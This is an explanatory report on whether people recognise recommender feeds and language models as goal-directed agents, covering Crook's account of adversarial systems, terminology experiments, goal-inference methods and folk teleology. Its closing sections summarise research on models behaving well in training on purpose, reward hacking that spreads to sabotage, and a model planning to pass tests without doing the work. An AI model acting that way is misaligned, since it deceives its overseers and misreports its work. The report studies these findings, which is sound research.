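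An agent that nobody recognises may also be harmless or helpful, but Crook is concerned with adversarial systems. He defines system A as adversarial towards system B if A behaves as if it were maximising a measure whose value depends on B acting against B's higher-order goals. A person's higher-order goals are those she chooses on reflection and must coordinate her actions over time to achieve, such as being healthy or doing well at work. Roughly, an action goes against such a goal if it makes success less likely than a reasonable alternative would.

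Suppose a viewer wants to be asleep by eleven. At a quarter to eleven, her chance of managing it is 80% if she puts her phone down and 40% if she watches another video. Watching goes against her goal, even if she enjoys the video. This can happen even if the feed has no data about her bedtime and nobody designed it to keep her awake.

When people recognise an agent that may be working against them, Crook argues, they think about how it could get in their way, and then they avoid it, fight it or compromise with it. When they don't recognise one, they are less careful and can slip into habits that don't serve their goals. He proposes four conditions which, if they all hold, make the failure to recognise an agent part of the explanation for a harm:

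1. The person suffers harm because she acts against her higher-order goals while interacting with an AI system.
2. The system is adversarial with respect to her.
3. The harm depends on the system's agential properties. Without them, it would have been less severe or would not have happened.
4. The harm depends on her failure to recognise the system as an agent. If she had recognised it, the harm would have been less severe or would not have happened.

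### The case of digital addiction

Crook thinks that habitual overuse of platforms with recommendation systems plausibly meets all four conditions.

Crook has good evidence of harm. Many people say they spend more time on such platforms than they would like, which directly compares what they do with what they want. He also cites a correlation between excessive use and poor mental health, but this is weaker evidence, because unhappiness may lead people to watch more.

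He argues that the systems are adversarial because advertising gives platforms a reason to capture attention. Companies often keep their exact measures private, but he thinks it is clear that the systems behave as if they were maximising something close to time spent. Kuaishou's published playing-time score supports this. However, that score counts a video watched to the end the same whether the viewer has a free evening or is losing sleep to watch it. So a feed can be adversarial to a viewer who has already seen as much as she wanted, even if it wasn't adversarial to her an hour earlier.

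Crook cites one study in which recommender systems increased excessive use of video websites, and another that linked personalisation on social media to addictive behaviour. He infers that the systems' agential properties (goal-directedness, flexibility and learned strategies) are the most plausible explanation. He may well be right, but the harm might have happened without them, because an endless supply of free videos might keep people up late in any order. A comparison with a feed that showed the same videos by date would be better evidence.

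The remaining question is whether recognising the system as an agent would have helped. Crook calls this the most contentious of his conditions because such recognition is hard to define and measure. He relies on two papers about the words people use for computer systems. He reasons that if perceptions of agency affect behaviour, people should react differently to more and less agent-like descriptions. He calls this evidence "merely suggestive".

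### What's in a name

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, mostly with people in Britain. In one, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence", on statements including that it "has intentions". They saw artificial intelligence as more human-like than most of the other terms, and the choice of term explained 14% of the variation in these ratings. So a name can change how much agency people attribute to a system, at least on a questionnaire. The choice of term made no significant difference to how well people thought the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human.

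In the other experiment, 622 people read about an employee who was either given a task or evaluated by a human manager or one of six kinds of system. People trusted "artificial intelligence" less than "an algorithm", which fits Crook's idea that people are warier when they see more agency. But they also trusted "artificial intelligence" less than "a robot". A robot has a body, so on Crook's account that word should have made people wary.

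The findings in Candrian and Scherer's *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (2023) fit Crook's idea badly. They asked 286 people to predict students' grades over 12 rounds with the help of a forecasting system. Half believed the system was "AI" and half believed it was "algorithmic", but everyone received the same forecasts. These were nearly perfect except in the sixth round, when the forecast was wrong by more than 20%. After this mistake, average trust was 67 out of 100 among people who thought they were using AI and 57 among those who thought they were using an algorithm. Among 657 other people who forecast stock and cryptocurrency prices, the gap was smaller but in the same direction (67 against 63).

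If "AI" sounds more like an agent, people were less cautious towards the more agent-like system just after it had failed. Candrian and Scherer plausibly suggest that people expect a system that learns not to repeat its mistakes. But they also described to participants how each system worked, so being told that a system learns may have mattered more than its name.

Neither paper tests Crook's condition, because none of the systems was working against the participants and nobody developed a bad habit. Both papers also report what people said about a system, while Crook treats recognising an agent as an automatic, unconscious judgement. A new name could change someone's questionnaire answers without changing that judgement.

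### The opposite worry

Many people who write about AI think the real danger is that people attribute too much agency to it. Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, argues that treating AI systems as human-like exaggerates what they can do and distorts moral judgements about them, including who is responsible for what they do and how far to trust them. She describes a study in which health professionals rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with less than 5% of physicians' answers. Placani thinks it is a mistake to attribute empathy to a program, because empathy involves sharing another person's feelings. A patient who makes this mistake may trust the program for a reason unrelated to the quality of its advice.

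*The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) makes the worry more serious by arguing that people can sincerely accept that nobody is there when they talk to a chatbot and still feel that somebody is. During human evolution, every partner in a fluent conversation was a living body that could be hungry or hurt, so people's brains treat fluent, responsive language as near-certain evidence of such an agent. Chatbots now provide the language without the body, and Macrine expects the feeling to grow stronger as they become more fluent. She bases her account on predictive processing rather than a special detection device, so the failed tests of HADD do little to undermine it.

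This could also be used against Crook. If people can't help seeing minds in machines, encouraging them to see more agency might do more harm than good. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a paper about ethicists' own biases, suggests that an over-sensitive agency detector draws ethicists' attention to AI systems. Crook may likewise have mistaken a ranking formula for an adversary.

But Crook's definition of an adversary requires only that a system behave as if it were maximising a certain measure, not that it have a mind, and researchers can check that against what the system does. He also replies to Placani that people can make both mistakes. Neither "tool" nor "agent" is a reliable guide to these systems, so people will underestimate their agency in some settings and overestimate it in others.

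That reply would be too easy if it could fit any result, but Crook predicts that people will underestimate agency where the cues for recognising it are missing. Macrine's theory, which she limits to conversational systems, similarly predicts that people's reactions will depend on the signals a system gives off, whatever they believe about it. A chatbot gives off strong signals, while a feed that never addresses its viewer gives off very few. So if Macrine is right about chatbots, there is some reason to expect people to miss a feed's agency.

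Crook and Macrine differ mainly over what to do. Crook suggests that, if experiments support his view, the law could require companies to tell users that they are interacting with a partly agential system. Macrine doubts that information changes automatic judgements, and would redesign interfaces instead. Her doubt is a serious problem for a written notice, because Crook himself thinks people recognise agents automatically.

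### An experiment that would help

To test whether recognition would reduce the harm, researchers would have to change how much agency people see in a feed without changing the feed itself. They could recruit people who want to spend less time on a short-video app and ask each to set a nightly limit. The main outcome would be how many minutes people went over their limits, which would measure harm by their own goals rather than the researchers'.

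For a month, the same recommendation model would choose everyone's videos, with watch time as its objective. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four versions of the app:

- the ordinary feed;
- the feed with a moving strip that showed which videos the system was considering and how their ranking changed when the viewer lingered on one;
- the feed with an equally distracting strip about the weather;
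- the ordinary feed with a nightly message that the company earns more when people watch for longer.

The weather strip is necessary because people might leave any app with a cluttered screen. The message would show whether people become careful when they think about the company, even if they see no agent in the feed. Using a cartoon face as the sign of agency would be a mistake, because people might like it and stay longer.

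The researchers would also need to check whether the ranking strip had worked. Asking about agency at the start could prompt people to look for it, so they would do better to wait until the end of the month and then ask people to describe the feed in their own words. Because the strip would also teach people how the feed works, another group could read the same facts as plain text, to separate the effect of knowing those facts from the effect of recognizing an agent. The study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

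If people with the ranking strip saw more agency in the feed and kept to their limits better than people with the weather strip or the written facts, that would support Crook's condition. If they saw more agency but stayed up just as late, the condition would fail for this kind of feed. If the message about the company worked equally well, people would need a reason to be careful but wouldn't need to see the feed as an agent.

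## Can a goal be read from behaviour when there is no body to watch?

A baby who sees a ball jump over a wall can work out where the ball is going. A video feed doesn't move through space, so to reason about it in the same way, people must first decide what counts as an outcome, a route and an obstacle.

The outcome is some quantity that the software can affect and an observer can measure. For a feed it might be minutes watched, and for a program that sets a hotel's room prices it might be profit. The route is the series of choices that leads to that outcome, such as showing one video and then another, or charging £90 on Monday and £110 on Thursday. An obstacle is anything that stops the usual choices from working, such as the viewer getting bored of cooking videos or the hotel across the road cutting its prices.

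The efficiency of a route through a maze depends on its length. Software has no distance to cover, so its efficiency depends on what each choice gives up, such as minutes not watched or profit not earned. The pricing program is efficient if no other price would have brought in more profit, given the information it had about demand. Equifinality means that the software still reaches the same outcome when an obstacle appears, because it changes its choices. Suppose cooking videos vanish from a platform for a week. If the feed switches a keen cook to gardening videos and she watches for as long as before, it has reached the same outcome through different choices.

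A viewer can rarely check for either, because she sees neither the options the software rejected nor a record of its choices over time.

### Running a plan backwards

Someone with a goal plans by working out which actions would achieve it. An observer can do the reverse and work out which goal would have made the actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, call this inverse planning and describe it with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. A goal is likely if it was plausible to begin with and if someone who had it would probably have acted as this agent did:

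P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

Here P(x | y) means the probability of x if y is true, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer scales the results so that the probabilities of all the candidate goals add up to 1. The first term on the right comes from a model of planning. In this model, the agent receives a penalty for every step until it reaches its goal, so it usually takes the shortest path but sometimes makes mistakes.

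To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a dot moving through a maze with three possible destinations, A, B and C. At various points the dot stopped and the participants rated how likely each destination was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it was less likely to be heading for B, because the gap was a faster route there.

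The best version of the model, which allowed the dot's goal to change occasionally, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings. But a crude rule that used only the dot's last move scored 0.96. In another experiment, 23 people watched several journeys from different starting points and predicted the next one. If the dot kept making a detour through the same spot, people expected it to do so again. A model that allowed for stops along the way scored 0.96, against 0.54 for the rule. So the last move is often enough to identify a simple goal, but equifinality, or reaching the same end by different routes, can be seen only across several journeys.

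These experiments can't show whether people would have noticed a goal unprompted, because the instructions described the dots as members of an intelligent alien species. Participants only had to work out which goal a dot had. Methods that infer goals automatically have a similar limit. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) points out that the standard approach starts from records that already separate an agent's observations from its actions, so someone must have identified the agent first.

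### What one viewer can learn

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that her feed pursues watch time. Each of the feed's choices fits that goal with probability 0.8 if the feed pursues it and 0.5 if it doesn't.

Her starting odds are 1 to 9. Each fitting choice multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each choice that doesn't fit multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If she sees ten choices and nine of them fit, the odds become:

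(1 ÷ 9) × 1.6⁹ × 0.4 ≈ 3.05

This is a probability of about 75%. If she sees only two choices and both fit, the odds are (1 ÷ 9) × 1.6² ≈ 0.28, which is a probability of about 22%.

Even someone who watches a hundred videos in an evening may be able to judge whether a choice fits in only two cases, because she rarely has any idea what else the feed could have shown her. Nine fitting choices out of ten is also slightly more than expected. A feed that really pursued watch time would average eight, which would raise the probability to only 43%. Sixteen out of twenty would raise it to 84%.

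The evidence is therefore spread over many users and long periods. Each viewer has only a tiny share of it and no easy way to combine it with anyone else's. The company has records of millions of choices and could be almost certain of the system's goal within an afternoon.

More data doesn't always help. The calculation compared a feed that pursues watch time with one whose choices fit that goal only half the time. A more natural alternative is a feed that tries to show people what they enjoy. Since people tend to watch what they enjoy, its choices might fit the watch-time goal with probability 0.75. Nine fitting choices out of ten would then raise the probability from 10% to only 14%. If the two explanations predicted the same choices in every case observed, more cases of the same kind couldn't separate them. Someone would have to find or create a case where the predictions differ, such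 as a video that people hate but can't stop watching.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a test for whether there is an agent. It compares two descriptions of the same behaviour, one as the work of a device and the other as the work of an agent. A device follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "turn right when there is a wall in front". An agent has a goal and mostly does whatever is best for reaching it. The test starts by giving each description a probability of one half, then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities based on how well each description predicts the behaviour.

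They tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the method classified it as almost certainly a device, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid the walls. When it went straight to a balloon, the method gave a probability of over 99% that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it headed for one balloon and then switched to another, it counted as an agent only if the method allowed for changes of goal.

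On this approach, even something that only reacts can count as an agent. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that picks moves by reacting to the current position. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. Similarly, a single scoring rule might explain everything a feed does, but that wouldn't make talk of goals redundant. The rule is short because it states what training rewards, so it describes a goal. A description of the mechanism that turns a viewer's history into a list of videos would be much longer.

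To apply the test, an observer needs a full record of the system's inputs and outputs, a clear boundary around the system and a list of goals it might have. She doesn't need to interfere with the system. A platform's logs might be enough, but one viewer's history would not be.

### What would it have done otherwise?

A record of behaviour can mislead. A rock that happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would be perfect at reducing the flow of water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. They propose that an agent is a system that would have adapted its behaviour if its actions had affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change its prices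 if it learned that its customers had become less sensitive to price. The rock does not fit, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is usually on the right, and the mouse usually moves the way it aims but sometimes slips the other way, so it learns to aim right. The researchers then change the ice so that the mouse usually slides in the opposite direction. If it is after the cheese, it will learn to aim left. By making many such changes and seeing which ones alter the mouse's behaviour, the researchers can work out what it is trying to affect. To separate the cheese from things that matter only as a means to it, they also block each thing's further effects and check whether the mouse still responds to changes in that thing.

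By this criterion, a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error. The finished system is usually no longer learning and wouldn't adapt, but the training process would. Kuaishou keeps training its feed on fresh data, so a test would have to cover the model and its training together, which is even less like an object someone could watch than the feed is.

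The criterion can also reveal a goal that a system's designers meant to remove. Other researchers had worried that recommenders might push people towards extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict. They suggested rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such models from records of how past users reacted. If people started reacting differently to recommended videos, the records would change, then the model, and then the recommendations, so the recommender would still be adapting to its own influence on people.

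This test requires the most access of the three. Someone has to change how the system's outputs affect the world, let it learn again and see what it does. A platform could do this. An outsider could run part of the test with automated accounts that suddenly stop watching one kind of video, but couldn't retrain the model.

### How much of a goal?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Their score depends on how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random:

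score = average log-probability of its choices, assuming the goal − average log-probability of its choices, guessing at random

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes it wants the cheese has an average log-probability of −0.50, and a coin toss has −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided it would score the same, because the score measures whether the cheese explains the behaviour, not whether the mouse likes cheese.

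A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect, and it scores lower when the goal is easy to reach. In one experiment on a small grid, researchers enlarged the target area, and a perfect player's score fell because many other ways of behaving would also have reached the target. Similarly, if people would watch almost anything in an app, long viewing times are weak evidence that the feed is pursuing viewing time.

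The method can work even when nobody knows what the goal might be. MacDermott and colleagues mention a recommender suspected of influencing users' preferences in some unknown way. Software can search a large class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the recommender's choices. Researchers must be able to try out different ways of behaving in the system's environment, so past records alone aren't enough. They must also choose what to measure, and the recommender could get a low score because it was pursuing something they hadn't thought to record.

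### Trying this on language models

A language model's only direct output is text, which makes its goals awkward to test. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the highest possible score for "pursuing" its own output, so measuring a model against the text it writes reveals very little. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that people can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or a mate, but have no such starting point for a language model and are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. Recent studies therefore give models a task with an outcome outside the text.

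Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic stack simulated blocks. They wanted to separate a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't make full use of its abilities, so they defined goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

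For example, suppose random towers average 15 cm and a model is capable of building one of 18 cm. If it builds one of 17 cm, it scores two thirds. The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing parts of the task separately. Most models were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower. Most were not fully goal-directed, and encouraging them in the prompt helped only somewhat. The researchers ran the tests in spring 2025, and the models are now well behind the best, so the method matters more than the scores. It measures how fully a model pursues a goal the researchers gave it, and it can't uncover a goal they don't know about.

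Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in text mazes for *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model's performance didn't change significantly when they rotated or reflected a maze or swapped the start and the goal, as one would expect if it was pursuing the goal rather than repeating familiar moves. But in one kind of maze it picked up a key that opened nothing in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. Someone who saw only those runs could reasonably conclude that its goal was to collect keys.

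Arghal and colleagues argue that researchers should look inside models as well as observing their behaviour. They recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's position from the model's internal activity, and found that its moves broadly fitted this map. Such a map could help researchers distinguish a model that isn't pursuing the goal from one that is mistaken about where the goal is.

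An inferred goal is easiest to check when the true goal is known. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a check in which researchers edit a simulated agent's mental state, then compare the goal their model predicts with the goal the agent adopts. Outsiders cannot run this check on a commercial feed.

### Is there anything to miss?

There may be no fact for these tests to find. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system has agency depends on choices the observer has already made: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which actions originate in it, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame and consider them arbitrary. One can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock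 has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. On this view, a viewer who sees no agent in her feed has only chosen a different frame, not made a mistake.

Looking inside the system may not show whether it has a goal either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by observing behaviour or by searching a model's internal states for goals.

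*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that Abel and colleagues' view would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The view does imply this, which is a reason to dislike the view but not to think it false.

Something can depend on a frame and still be a fact once someone has chosen the frame. A passenger walking through a train might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Similarly, suppose an observer decides to study a feed's recommendations and the minutes people watch. The recommendations either would or would not change if cooking videos stopped holding people's attention, and two people who disagree about whether to call the feed an agent should get the same result when they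 test this.

Kenton and colleagues' test establishes facts of this kind if its assumptions hold. They accept that the results depend on which variables researchers include. If researchers included minutes watched but left out Kuaishou's playing-time score, minutes watched could look like the goal. Once researchers have chosen the variables, though, the experiment shows how the system responds to a change.

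Orseau and colleagues' test establishes less. They call their probability subjective, and an observer with different background knowledge or a different list of goals could get another answer from the same record. MacDermott and colleagues' score falls in between. Once researchers have chosen what to measure, there is a fact about how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour in the conditions they studied. But the goal might stop predicting the behaviour in new conditions, for example if the system had been pursuing a different goal that usually coincided with the first. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's could help tell the two goals apart.

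A viewer can be wrong about how a feed responds to her, whatever anyone means by "agent". Suppose she taps "like" on every poem but closes the app soon afterwards, and never likes videos of car crashes but keeps watching them. If she thinks the feed shows her more of what she has tapped "like" on, she will expect more poems, but a feed that pursues watch time will show her more crashes. She has overlooked that the feed responds to how long she stays. An engineer could have predicted the crashes from the scoring rule without mentioning goals, so Abel and colleagues may still be right that she hasn't overlooked an agent in any deeper sense.

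## Do people recognise that training selects for something?

An engineer who knows a feed's scoring rule can predict what the feed will do, because training shaped it to score well by that rule. Other people may never think about the training. Researchers have rarely asked them about it, but have spent decades asking people about natural selection, the best-studied optimizer without a mind. Animals with slight differences that help them survive and breed leave more young, who tend to inherit those differences. This process produced wings and eyes without any planning.

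### Trees that make oxygen for animals

A biologist can accept that birds have wings in order to fly. Flying helped the birds' ancestors survive and breed, which is why birds have wings today. But trees release oxygen as a by-product of making their own food, not so that animals can breathe, and would release it even if there were no animals.

People often accept the claim about oxygen too. In *Function, goals and intention* (1999), the psychologist Deborah Kelemen calls this habit promiscuous teleology, which means explaining natural objects of every type, as well as tools, by their purpose. She thinks it probably grows out of children's early understanding of what people intend and what they make things for. In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999), Kelemen found that children in the first, second and fourth grades were more likely than adults to explain the features of living and nonliving things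 by purpose.

Adults may have the same habit but keep it in check. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013) describes a test of physicists, chemists and geologists from top American universities, who should be very good at keeping it in check. They judged 100 statements true or false, either at leisure or with 3.2 seconds for each. Thirty wrongly explained something in nature by its purpose, and the other 70 were controls to check that people could still read and judge properly at that speed. Time pressure raised the error rate by 14 percentage points on the purpose statements and by 3 on the controls. The scientists made fewer mistakes about purpose than students did, but no fewer than humanities scholars, so the benefit seems to come from long education rather than from science in particular.

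Americans might have learned the habit from growing up in a culture where most people believe that God made the world. Rottman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, gave the task to 105 students in Beijing, whose self-rated belief in gods averaged 1.81 out of 5. Time pressure raised their errors by 14 points on the purpose statements and 6 on the controls. Students who believed in gods did no worse than the others, while those who knew more biology and geology did better. Adena Schachner and her colleagues found that Chinese children also explain nature too freely by purpose, though less so in higher grades. Chinese adults in that research gave such explanations only where science supports them.

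A more basic problem is that people in a hurry may agree with more false statements of any kind. In *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, Roberts, Handley and Polito compared the purpose statements with other false ones, such as that houses have doorbells to make dogs bark. The table shows how many of each kind people accepted, first among 200 people recruited online and then among 168 students.

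| Statements | Accepted with no time limit | Accepted within 3.2 seconds | Effect of time pressure, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False purposes in nature (online) | 38% | 55% | 0.79 |
| Other false statements (online) | 5% | 14% | 1.03 |
| False purposes in nature (students) | 39% | 60% | 0.96 |
| Other false statements (students) | 5% | 15% | 1.48 |

Time pressure had more effect on the purpose statements when measured in percentage points, but more effect on the other false statements when measured in standard deviations, because people varied much more in how they judged the purpose statements. It isn't obvious which comparison is fairer when one set of statements starts near zero. Roberts and colleagues also timed the online participants who had no time limit. They took a little under four and a half seconds to answer, both when they accepted a purpose statement and when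 they rejected one. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people believe such statements at once and need extra effort to reject them.

So the speeded task is weak evidence about people's underlying beliefs. *Means to an end* replicated the rise under time pressure, but that doesn't settle what causes it. The unhurried answers are better evidence. With no time limit, people accepted nearly four in ten false statements about purpose and only one in twenty of the other false statements.

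Someone who accepts that clouds are for raining needn't believe that anybody designed them. In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, ojalehto, Waxman and Medin point out that Indigenous people often give such answers although they know far more about local ecology than most Western-educated adults. A person who says that trees are for birds to nest in may be describing how the two depend on each other. This is a good reason not to treat every purpose statement as a mistake about causes. It is less helpful in explaining the results from Beijing, because Rottman's team reasoned that people in a culture that stresses relationships should accept more purposes even without time pressure, but found some signs that Chinese students accepted fewer.

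### How moths become darker

Questions about how a species changes show more clearly what people think causes adaptation. Shtulman (2006), in *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, used the peppered moth, which in the textbook account became darker as industrial soot blackened its surroundings. On Darwin's theory, moths that happened to be darker survived better and left more young, but no individual moth changed colour. Many people instead imagine the whole species changing together, with each generation a little darker than its parents because moths now need to be dark. Shtulman calls Darwin's view variational and the mistaken one transformational.

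He gave a test of 30 questions to 42 high school and college students at Harvard's summer school and to three biologists. He asked them to answer according to Darwin's theory, whatever they believed themselves. In one task they shaded five rows of moths to show samples from different points in the nineteenth century. Only 22% drew something close to dark moths spreading through a pale population. Another 47% drew rows in which all the moths darkened together, and the remaining drawings were unclear.

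Another question described woodpeckers with beaks an inch long whose only food lay an inch and a half under the bark. Participants had to say whether a chick was more likely to have a longer or a shorter beak than its parents. Neither is more likely, because mutations are random, and 42% of participants gave this answer and this reason. But 36% expected a longer beak because the birds needed one.

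In the most revealing question, participants had to choose which explanation for a youth basketball team winning more games was most like Darwin's. The options were that the players had grown over the summer, that they had improved with experience, that they had practised harder, or that more people had tried out for the same number of places. 49% chose the last option, the only one that explains the improvement by who got into the team.

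Of the 42 students, 19 reasoned in the transformational way, 15 mixed the two views, and eight understood selection. The 19 used phrases like "need to" and "in order to" three times as often as the eight who understood it. Fewer than half of the 19 said that no class or book had adequately explained natural selection to them. The sample was small, but these students were studying during their summer holidays, and there is little reason to think the general public would have done better.

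### A leader at the front of the flock

Chi (2005), in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, offers an explanation that covers much more than biology. She contrasts direct processes with emergent ones. The circulation of blood is direct because each part, such as the pumping heart or the valves that open and close in order, does a particular job that helps move the blood. The spread of dye through water is emergent. Dye and water molecules all bounce around at random, but because more dye molecules start on one side, more of them wander away from it than back, and the colour spreads although no molecule is heading anywhere in particular. Similarly, a traffic jam can creep backwards while every car in it moves forwards.

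Chi proposes that people learn to understand direct processes early in life and then interpret emergent ones the same way, by looking for a part in charge. For example, they see birds flying in a V and assume the front bird leads the rest. An eighth-grader explaining how carbon dioxide leaves the blood told researchers that "it wants to get out into a lower concentration". This could be a figure of speech, but the pupil also described the oxygen coming in first and the carbon dioxide leaving afterwards, as if the gases were taking turns. Chi calls her ideas speculative, and a few pupils' answers can't show that one habit of thought causes so many mistakes. But her account fits Shtulman's students, who looked for a change in the moths themselves rather than in which moths survived.

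People see purpose everywhere in nature, even in rain clouds, yet many of them miss selection, the process that gives wings a purpose. Anyone can see what a wing is for by watching a bird, but nobody watches selection happen across thousands of birds and many generations. Someone who wonders where the wing's purpose came from has two simpler answers, that somebody made it for flying or that birds needed to fly.

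*The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* (Varella, 2018) distinguishes between the abilities to see what a thing is for, what an animal is trying to do, and what a person believes. None of these requires any idea of how the thing came to be that way. A person can therefore imagine a wish in a bird and still miss the selection that shaped it.

### Training a single number

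Training an AI model involves as little foresight as natural selection does. The smallest possible example is a model that consists of one number, *w*. The objective is to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = (w − 3)²

The loss is 0 when *w* is 3 and grows as *w* moves away from 3 in either direction. At each step, a program works out the slope of the loss, which is 2 × (w − 3), and moves *w* a little way downhill. With a step size of 0.1, the rule is:

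new w = w − 0.1 × 2 × (w − 3)

If *w* starts at 0, the slope is −6 and the new *w* is 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next *w* is 1.08, then 1.464. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 3. After 20 steps *w* is about 2.97, and it keeps approaching 3 without reaching it. If *w* starts at 10, it falls to 8.6, then 7.48, and approaches 3 from above.

The procedure reliably reaches the same outcome from different starting points, so it is goal-directed in the sense that matters here. But nothing in *w* represents an aim. After two steps *w* is 1.08, and nobody could tell from that number that *w* was moving towards 3. The 3 is in the loss, which a programmer wrote. If she changes the 3 to 7, the program will take *w* to 7, but *w* will stay at 5 if she stops the program and sets it to 5.

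A large language model has billions of such numbers, and the first loss it is trained on usually measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The program adjusts all the numbers at once, each in the direction that reduces the loss. Nobody knows in advance what the numbers should be or writes down the behaviour they will produce.

### Does the model want what training rewarded?

It is easy to confuse the training process with the finished model. Training optimizes something, but this doesn't mean that the trained model has goals of its own, and *w* plainly has none. If a model does have goals, they may not match the objective it was trained on. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and sugar, and who invented contraception and sweeteners.

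Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out this distinction in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They used "optimizer" more narrowly than this report has so far, only for a system that searches internally through options for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. People optimized the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't search for anything. A trained model might be like the cap, or it might search. If it does search, its objective could differ from the one used in training, as long as both led to similar behaviour there. Hubinger and colleagues worried that such a model would do well until its circumstances changed, and that it might behave well during training on purpose so that training would leave its objective alone.

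In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner disputed the related and common assumption that a model trained by reinforcement learning will come to want high scores. In this kind of training, a program scores what the model does and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Turner imagined a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing just before, which was about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because thinking about it has never led to a reward. He argued that reward is better understood as a tool that shapes a model than as a description of what the model will want.

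Both arguments imply that the training objective alone doesn't determine how a model will behave elsewhere, and experiments have since supported this. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The objective was only to reproduce such code. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

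Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in the same year. A model that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of its coding tasks also began to sabotage other work. When the researchers told it during training that such exploits were acceptable, it used them just as often and earned the same rewards, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

It is less clear whether Turner was right to doubt that models will aim at reward itself. Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model wrote out plans to make tests pass without doing the work, which is at least close to aiming at the score. It is harder to say whether any of these models has lasting goals or only a set of habits. Arghal and colleagues' maze experiments are better evidence of goal-directedness, but the model's destination came from the prompt and was never part of the training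 objective.

A person who understands that training optimizes something can therefore still be wrong about the model if they assume it pursues whatever its developers rewarded.

### From moths to models

There seems to be no study of whether lay people recognise that training pushes a model towards an objective. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) discusses folk theories, people's informal explanations of how a system works, and notes that ordinary users, researchers and policymakers all hold them. But it sorts misconceptions found in public debate and institutions' policies, and doesn't measure how common they are.

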